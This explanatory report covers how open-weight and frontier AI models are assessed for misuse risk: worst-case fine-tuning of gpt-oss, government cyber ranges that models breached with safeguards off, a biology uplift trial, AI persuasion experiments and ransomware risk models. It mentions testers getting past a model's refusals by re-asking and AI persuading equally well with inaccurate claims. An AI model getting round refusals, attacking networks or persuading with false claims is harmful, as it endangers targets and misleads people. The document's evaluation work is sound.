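The researchers did not give the rival open models the same further training as gpt-oss. Suppose, with invented scores, that gpt-oss gets 70 after further training and a rival gets 65 as released. The release of gpt-oss seems to advance open models by five points. But if the rival would have reached 72 with the same training, the release does not advance them at all. The comparison therefore overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, so the conclusion that this risk is small is somewhat safer. It also understates how dangerous the rivals already were. In a more even comparison,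 with gpt-oss as released and without web search, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

Other weaknesses in the study make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small and contained no examples of unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only basic tools. OpenAI had also removed or reduced some of the biology in gpt-oss's original training data, and the researchers did not try putting it back. o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this filtering, did about as well in biology. This suggests that the missing text may not matter much, but an attacker with millions of dollars could restore it and test whether it does. The study is a serious estimate of the worst case, but the true maximum could be higher.

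The hacking results also soon became outdated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. A finding that gpt-oss lagged behind the best hosted models was therefore weak evidence of how the next open model would do.

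### Tests of later open-weight models

Public tests of later open-weight models have generally been less aggressive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and on the networks it matched a model released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, which AISI got round by asking again a few times.

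AISI did not try to get the most out of either model, and says its results probably underestimate their abilities slightly. A slight underestimate is plausible for hacking, where further training improved gpt-oss only a little. It would be a riskier assumption for biology, where gpt-oss improved a lot. This bias is the opposite of the one in OpenAI's comparison, because AISI put too little effort into the models whose risk it was assessing.

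The open models were also much cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models that AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $20,000 could buy about 235 runs with the closed models or nearly 17,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Comparing models at the same number of runs therefore understates what the cheaper ones offer an attacker, unless the target locks attackers out after a few failures.

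British and American government testers jointly examined another model, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and was due to release the weights by 27 July. Testing between those dates makes sense because a developer can still change its mind about releasing the weights, though 11 days leaves little time for further training of the kind OpenAI did.

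### AISI's simulated networks

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Counting steps gives earlier warning than counting complete successes, because a model that always reaches step 16 and one that never gets past step 1 would both score zero out of ten.

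The number of steps completed was still rising when the attempts reached their limit of 100 million tokens, so the result is a lower bound even for this network. However, the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

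AISI later reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 65% for the earlier version and 26% to 88% for the newer one, and the results of two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

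"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed there, but AISI pointed out that it got stuck in the office part of the network. Because the model never reached the industrial equipment, the failure gave almost no evidence about whether it could attack that equipment.

Test results also depend on which version of the model was tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the version of Mythos Preview that went to outside users in April was much stronger than an early internal version used in some tests. Some people argued, partly from those tests, that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one can underestimate its own model in the same way.

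### When models pass every test

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that by May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set of short hacking tests, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, their success rates would have been too high for AISI to calculate how long a task they could handle. Once models solve everything in a test, it can no longer measure how much more they could do or which of them is better.

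AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, announced that two had done so with their hacking safeguards switched off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

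Twelve successes in 12 runs put the true success rate at 78% or higher, with 95% confidence. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If a gang could get the model without its safeguards, it could afford nearly 120 such runs with $20,000.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is fair for the task the models faced, since better tools or a human helper might have improved their performance. But the task was easier than AISI had intended. Help Net Security explains that a mistake in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. One Windows security feature was also switched off, and no security team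 was watching. The results are strong evidence about what the models can do once inside a network like this one, but much weaker evidence about whether they could break in from outside.

A test that one model always fails and the next always passes gives developers little warning. The warning for open-weight models may be somewhat longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with similar hacking abilities to become available during 2027, based on AISI's estimates of how far they lag behind.

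In December 2025, AISI reported that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting biology experiments, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The developer of such a model can no longer rule out danger by showing that the model performs below expert level, and instead needs to find another step that an attacker requires and the model can't do.

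Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It warned that it might soon be impossible to rule out that a model has reached the next capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance that triggers stronger safeguards. A model that passes every available test may still be unable to help someone build a weapon, because the tests cover only part of what an attack requires. But the developer can no longer cite failed tests as evidence that the model is below the threshold. The Forum suggests that a developer in this position either add safeguards as a precaution or simulate larger parts of the attack, including with human participants. Safeguards are quicker to put in place, but few of them would last on an open-weight model.

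## Measuring what the model adds to existing means

A model can outscore most virologists on a written test without making anyone much more dangerous. Its users might have found the same answers with a search engine, might not understand them, or might lack the laboratory skill to use them. Capability evaluations test the model alone, so they don't measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it.

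Let $p_1$ be the share of people who complete a task with the model and $p_0$ the share who complete it without. Researchers report uplift as either the difference, $p_1 - p_0$, or the ratio, $p_1/p_0$. An assessor should give both, because they can leave very different impressions. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% triples the share but adds only two percentage points.

### How an uplift trial works

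The most reliable way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. Assignment has to be random because, if people choose their own group, the most motivated may pick the model and succeed because of their motivation rather than the model. The comparison group should also have whatever an attacker would have anyway, which nearly always includes the internet.

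The task in a trial should include the steps where most people fail. A trial in which novices write a laboratory plan may show that a model improves plans, but not that anyone could carry them out. Researchers should define success before they see any results, since a trial that measures 20 things will probably produce a striking result by chance. They also need enough participants, and more of them if success is rare. Finally, participants need time to learn how to use the model, because someone who has tried a chatbot for an hour poorly represents an attacker who has months to practise.

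### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked independently in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so nobody built anything dangerous.

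Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included useless ones, and try again when they failed. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups.

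The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them. After the trial, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because they had supplied too little starting material. Such a change would normally be worrying, but they made it before learning who had been in which group.

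Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, against 55% of the internet group, and they did so around six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which is plausible for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

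Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but they may have made no difference or even slightly reduced a novice's chance of success.

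### What nine successes can exclude

For the core tasks alone, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence.) The trial therefore can't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of success, for example from 4% to 8%.

The trial can exclude much larger gains in percentage points, since a standard formula applied to the same counts gives a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 points. The researchers had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices that much within eight weeks. A doubling of a small chance could still matter if many people tried, but estimating how much takes further assumptions about attackers and their other obstacles.

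Only a much larger trial could reliably show whether AI doubles people's chance of completing the core tasks. If it did, a trial of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time. For a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group.

The trial may also have understated what a practised user could do. Some participants hardly used the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. However, the heaviest users were no more successful at growing cells than the others, so more use alone may not have helped. Hong and colleagues also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

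*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that models may help people with basic university training in biology more than novices, because people with training can ask better questions and judge the answers. It also describes a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This is compatible with the laboratory result, since tasks on a screen leave out the manual work that stopped most people in the laboratory.

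The trial's result is more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts four leading models released while the trial was running. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run such a trial for every model. He proposes running one perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide.

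The trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than one leading set of biology questions cost, and according to METR, money is not the main obstacle. Periodic trials also depend on the developer being able to tighten its safeguards after a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, so it would need the evidence before release.

### A field where AI had a clear effect

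Persuasion is easier to study because the model can do the whole task itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The researchers registered all four experiments in advance and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human.

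The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to debating champions. All except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
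| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points. Their lead over the coached debaters was measured in a separate experiment, and their other leads come from pooled results. Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. A model's average reply was 294 words and appeared almost at once, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to similar lengths and speeds, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, which would help a propagandist.

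The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. On average, participants who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, among the people Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again, the AI models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid to hold a conversation that typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes, and a campaign might struggle to hold strangers' attention for that long.

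The persuasion experiments could detect a difference of a few points because each group had about 1,000 conversations or more, and every conversation produced a score. In the laboratory trial, nine people completed the core tasks. The persuasion experiments also didn't require anyone to learn to use a model. The difference in results therefore partly reflects the difference between persuasion and biology, and partly how small an effect each study could detect.

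Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, rather than comparing people with and without AI. This comparison is right for a campaign that would otherwise hire canvassers. A small group of fraudsters with nobody to write messages would otherwise hold no conversations, so its gain from AI would be closer to the full 13 points. The same model can therefore add more for one attacker than for another, depending on what each would do without it.

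### Choosing what to compare the model with

Marginal risk extends this comparison from one person's success to society as a whole, so it depends on what the assessor assumes people could do without the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models:

1. Describe the misuse and who would commit it.
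2. Establish how much of a risk it already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Several described what a model could do but didn't establish what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such a study may be sound within its scope, but it doesn't show that open models have increased the risk.

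"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (February 2024) assesses marginal risk in two examples and reaches opposite conclusions. It rates the risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. It rates the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image editing was not new, but open models could be trained to depict a particular person, after which somebody with no skill could use them, sometimes on a phone. The conclusion about software flaws assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models can now take over simulated company networks, so that assumption needs checking again.

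An assessor can choose among several baselines, and each answers a different question.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | What the model adds for someone who would otherwise look things up | Leaves out human advisers and specialist software |
| No modern AI (for example, the technology of 2023) | What AI models together have added since then | Becomes harder to recreate each year |
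| Best open model already available | What this release adds to what attackers can already download | Rises with every release |

Even web search is a less stable baseline than it seems. Search engines now display AI summaries, which Hong and colleagues had to block, and four people in the internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally.

In a hypothetical example, 10% of novices complete a dangerous task with web search, 25% with the best open model available, and 28% with a new open model. The new model raises the completion rate by 18 percentage points over web search but only three over the best open model. If a report claims "low uplift" without naming the baseline, readers can't tell which comparison it means. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and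 recommends that they do.

For an open-weight release, a hosted model is a poor baseline because its developer can withdraw it. Suppose a developer releases weights because a hosted service already offers the same help. If the service later closes or improves its safeguards, people can still get that help from the weights, so the release adds much more than the developer estimated. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models avoids this problem.

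### How small additions accumulate

The new model in the example could be the sixth in a series of ten, each adding three percentage points to the previous best success rate. The first would raise the rate from 10% to 13%, and the tenth from 37% to 40%. If every developer allows releases that add less than five points, all ten models will pass, even though together they add 30 points.

Trials might not reveal the problem. By the standards Hong and colleagues used to plan theirs, detecting the sixth model's three points would take about 3,700 people in each group, while detecting the full 30 points would take just over 30. Ten trials of ordinary size, each comparing a model with the one before, could easily all show no significant difference.

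The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that it could produce exponential growth in risk. Growth would be exponential if each release multiplied the risk instead of adding a fixed amount. For example, ten successive increases of 10% would make the risk about 2.6 times as large.

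The same problem can arise when a developer uses a moving baseline to decide how much testing a model needs. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. This saves effort on models that add little. But closed models keep improving, so an open model could have abilities that once called for intensive evaluation and still qualify for the lighter measures. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm will follow.

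### Whether a developer answers only for its own addition

A developer might reply that it is responsible only for what its own release changes. If an attacker can already download an equally good model, withholding this one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. This argument has influenced company policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them reduce safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. As the brief points out, marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, so companies have a practical reason to prefer it.

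A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects to relying on marginal risk with the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This would not become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. The moral point is sound, but a second careless laboratory nearly doubles the total risk, so the marginal risk of each is almost the full 1%, whereas a second equally capable model may add little risk because an attacker needs only one.

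The developer's reply is therefore strongest when its model is a true substitute for an existing one that nobody can withdraw. It is weaker when the new model is cheaper or easier to run, or when the two models have different strengths, since an attacker can use both. It also does not address the series of ten, in which each developer can truthfully say that it added only three points.

Comparing every model with the same fixed date shows the total increase. If all ten developers compared their models with what people could do in 2023, they would report increases of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 points. A limit of 15 points would stop the sixth release, whichever company made it. The Frontier Model Forum says developers weigh both approaches, standards fixed at a point in time and assessments of marginal risk, when they set their thresholds.

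Fixed baseline dates also have drawbacks. The sixth developer has to hold back because of risk that the other five created, even though attackers can still use the fifth model. Defences also change, so a comparison with 2023 may overstate the danger if hospitals and software companies have since become harder to attack. Fewer people each year will remember how to do a task without AI, which will make the comparison group increasingly artificial. Zhang notes that developers would need a shared baseline for their results to be comparable, which is often difficult to establish.

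An assessor can report both figures. The change since the reference date helps show whether the overall risk has become unacceptable, and the comparison with the best available model shows how much this release would contribute. When the overall risk is too high but the release's contribution is small, one developer's restraint will achieve little unless others follow. Limits on every developer and better defences against the misuse would do more.

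## Estimating harm from a chain of assumptions

Capability tests and uplift trials measure how much a model helps with parts of an attack. The total harm also depends on factors that no test of the model can measure, such as how many people will attempt the attack and how much damage each successful attack will do. To combine these factors with the test results, an assessor builds a risk model, which is a scenario with numerical estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the steps from a first event to the harm, and risk estimation, which gives each step a likelihood and a severity.

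The approach comes largely from nuclear engineering. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. The study used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of cooling water, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

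### Turning a scenario into a sum

Take the company whose model might help small criminal groups hold businesses to ransom. Its assessor could estimate the yearly loss as

$$L = \text{groups} \times \text{attempts per group} \times P(\text{entry}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{entry}) \times \text{loss per success},$$

where "escape" means that the defenders don't stop the group before it does the damage. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

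| Factor | Median estimate | Where evidence might come from | How the model might change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | Police and insurance records | Easier attacks may attract more groups |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | Past cases, and the time an attempt takes | Automation saves time |
| Chance of entry | 0.1 | Capability tests and past cases | Finds flaws the group would miss |
| Chance of escaping the defenders | 0.1 | Experts, since most tests have no defenders | Unclear |
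| Loss per success | $2 million | Insurance claims | Probably little |

Multiplying the medians gives a long-run average of one successful attack and $2 million in losses a year. With those inputs, individual years would still vary by chance. If the 100 attempts are independent, about 37% of years would have no successful attack and 8% would have three or more.

Some of that loss would happen even without the model. Suppose each group would then make four attempts a year and get in 5% of the time, with the other factors unchanged. The loss would be $0.8 million, so the model adds $1.2 million. If safeguards keep the model from three quarters of the groups, it adds $0.3 million. The assessor should apply the safeguards to the added loss, not to the $2 million total, because a group that can't get help from the model can still attack without it.

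The chance of escape must be the chance for groups that have already got in, because getting in is evidence that the target is badly protected. Suppose an attacker succeeds at each of two steps 90% of the time against the half of businesses that are badly protected, and 10% of the time against the other half. Each step then succeeds 50% of the time on average. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true chance of completing both steps is 41%, because most attackers who pass the first step are facing a badly protected business.

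Many attacks can also succeed by more than one route. If a group can get in through a software flaw 6% of the time and with a stolen password 4% of the time, and the two are independent, its chance of getting in is $0.06 + 0.04 - 0.06 \times 0.04 \approx 0.1$. An assessor who includes only the software flaw will underestimate the harm and overestimate what fixing software flaws would achieve.

### A published model of ransomware

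*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Each model estimates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The attack steps in the models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do.

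The most fully documented scenario involves gangs of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. These are some of the inputs for a world in which AI gives the gangs no real help:

| Input | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs of this kind | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
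| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Average ransom, counting victims who don't pay as zero | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attack has nine uncertain steps, including the three in the table. Multiplying their most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of success. With 10 gangs, 200 attempts each and about $0.8 million per success, the loss comes to $102 million a year.

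Several of these inputs themselves come from chains of assumptions. The researchers reached the figure of ten gangs by starting from an estimated 700 hackers and groups that rent ransomware from larger gangs. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, then multiplied 200 by the shares that attack firms of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and get in through flaws in public-facing software (29%).

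Murray and colleagues also checked their figures against outside evidence. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year worldwide, reasonably close to the $813 million that one firm reported for 2024. This supports the product of the inputs, but half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would pass the same check. They also cite evidence for three or four successful attacks per person each year, or 30 to 40 for a gang of ten, but their inputs give about 13.

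To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated how each of ten factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. With five levels of difficulty, each expert made 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers online and estimated again.

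This took too long to repeat for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different kinds of security specialist, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. They combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each factor from its estimated range and multiplies the values together. For the small-firm ransomware scenario, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts' estimates gave these yearly losses:

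| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every task in both sets | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million estimate with the AI of 2025 isn't comparable to the earlier $102 million, so the small difference between them doesn't show that AI added almost nothing. The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, and the $102 million is a product of most likely values. When Murray and colleagues compared the averages of simulated distributions, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing.

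The two decreases were in espionage by states and ransomware against large firms. They occurred partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The decreases are also partly a product of the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. This removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

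The human experts estimated only the small-firm scenario, and they expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups largely agreed about the probabilities of individual steps but disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs. The estimates for the other eight scenarios come only from simulated experts, so they may well be too low.

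The results also describe the effect of AI in general on crime, not what one release adds. They assume that attackers can use the AI without safeguards, and they leave out how defenders would respond. Models improved so much at hacking during 2026 that the second row of the table may now be the better guide.

### The step that remains the bottleneck

When every step in a chain is necessary, making one step certain to succeed multiplies the chance of overall success by $1/p$, where $p$ was that step's previous chance of success. In the ransomware model, attackers succeed in running their malicious code half the time, so perfect help with this step would double their overall successes. They already succeed in sending stolen data out of the network 85% of the time, so perfect help with that step would increase overall successes by only 18%.

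This is why testers concentrate on bottlenecks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of cyber risk, gives the example of an attacker who, without a language model, rarely manages to navigate a large body of code.

Once a model has removed one bottleneck, another limits the harm. In the illustrative example, attackers have a 10% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of then evading the defenders. If the model raises the chance of getting in to 90%, the yearly loss rises from $2 million to $18 million. Raising that chance further can add at most 11% to the loss, while perfect evasion would multiply it by ten. The company should now test whether its model can evade detection, and businesses should spend more on detecting intruders.

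Some bottlenecks don't depend on the attacker's skill. The simulated experts in the ransomware study thought that AI would help little with spreading through a network that its owner has divided into isolated parts. If attackers' success at this step stays at 65%, even perfect AI help with every other step can't raise the overall chance of success above 65%. But that limit is about ten times the original 6.4%, so the added risk can still be large even when AI can't remove a bottleneck.

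The experts also thought that AI would do little to increase the share of victims who pay, which is only about 30%. The low payment rate limits the gangs' income more than the harm, because victims have to repair their systems whether or not they pay. In the researchers' figures, recovery makes up about four fifths of the cost. A fall in payments would reduce the harm mainly because some gangs would give up.

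### When every factor is set high

An assessor looking for the worst case might take a high value for each factor and multiply them. The resulting estimate of harm can be far higher than the assessor intended.

In the illustrative example, suppose each of the five factors is roughly lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1. The 95th percentile of each factor is then $e^{1.645} \approx 5.18$ times its median. For the number of groups, that means about 104 instead of 20. Setting all five factors at this level multiplies the loss by

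$$5.18^5 \approx 3{,}700,$$

which turns $2 million a year into about $7.5 billion.

Each of the five inputs has a 5% chance of being higher, but the result doesn't. If the factors are independent, some will probably turn out high and others low, so they partly cancel out. The variances of the logarithms add up, which gives the logarithm of the total a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The true 95th percentile is therefore

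$$e^{1.645 \times 2.24} \approx 40$$

times the median, or about $79 million. The chance of a loss above $7.5 billion is about one in 8,500.

If the factors move together perfectly, so that whenever one is at its 95th percentile the others are too, the larger figure is right. Real cases will usually fall in between.

| Correlation between the logarithms of each pair of factors | 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | Yearly loss |
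|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 40 | $79 million |
| 0.2 | 140 | $280 million |
| 0.5 | 580 | $1.2 billion |
| 1 (moving together perfectly) | 3,700 | $7.5 billion |

These figures are approximate because a probability can't exceed 1, while a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. With a median of 0.1, about 1% of the distribution lies above 1. This barely affects the 95th percentile, but it matters more at higher percentiles, where the formula starts to include success probabilities above 1.

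The ransomware study shows the same effect with less tidy distributions. For the AI of October 2025, multiplying the simulated experts' 95th percentiles for every factor gives about $45 billion a year, about 25 times the simulation's 95th percentile of $1.75 billion.

Some of the dependence between factors has real-world causes. A cheap, automated hacking tool could attract more groups, let each make more attempts, and improve their chances of entry and escape, raising all these factors together. Other causes make one factor fall as another rises. Larger businesses have more to lose but usually protect themselves better, and a wave of successful attacks will prompt others to improve their defences. An assessor who thinks the cheap tool is plausible within the envelope should write it down as a separate scenario with its own estimates, because readers can question a scenario more easily than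 a correlation of 0.5.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for this kind of problem. These are diagrams in which each factor's probability depends on the factors linked to it. An assessor can use one to show that both entry and escape depend on the attacker's tool, and can revise the estimates when new evidence arrives. The ransomware study uses a fairly simple network, but more complicated ones soon need more probabilities than experts can sensibly provide. A factor that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

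A worst-case estimate should state its percentile and the assumed dependence between the factors. For example, the company could report a yearly loss of $79 million at the 95th percentile if the factors are independent and $1.2 billion if they are moderately correlated. A reader who sees only a "worst case" of $7.5 billion can't tell that it assumes all five factors turn out badly at once.

The estimate should also state whether its central figure is a median or an average. The $2 million is a median. If the factors are independent, the average is about $24 million, because a small chance of a very large loss raises it well above the median. A company that multiplied its best guesses and called the result the expected loss would understate that loss by a factor of about 12.

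### Experts who disagree

Suppose one expert puts the chance of escaping the defenders at 1% and another puts it at 20%. With the other factors at their medians, the first estimate implies a yearly loss of $0.2 million and the second $4 million. Averaging the two probabilities gives a loss of $2.1 million, which is a reasonable expected value if the assessor trusts both experts equally. But reporting only the average hides that one expert's estimate is 20 times the other's.

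The assessor should first find out why the two experts disagree. The first may be thinking of businesses that monitor their networks day and night, and the second of businesses that don't. If so, the assessor can split the scenario in two and ask both experts about each kind of business, and they may then agree.

If experts still disagree, the estimate should preserve their disagreement. Murray and colleagues took all the values in each simulated draw from a single expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stayed together and the final distribution covered the full range of opinion. Averaging the experts' answers first would have narrowed that range and probably lowered the 95th percentile.

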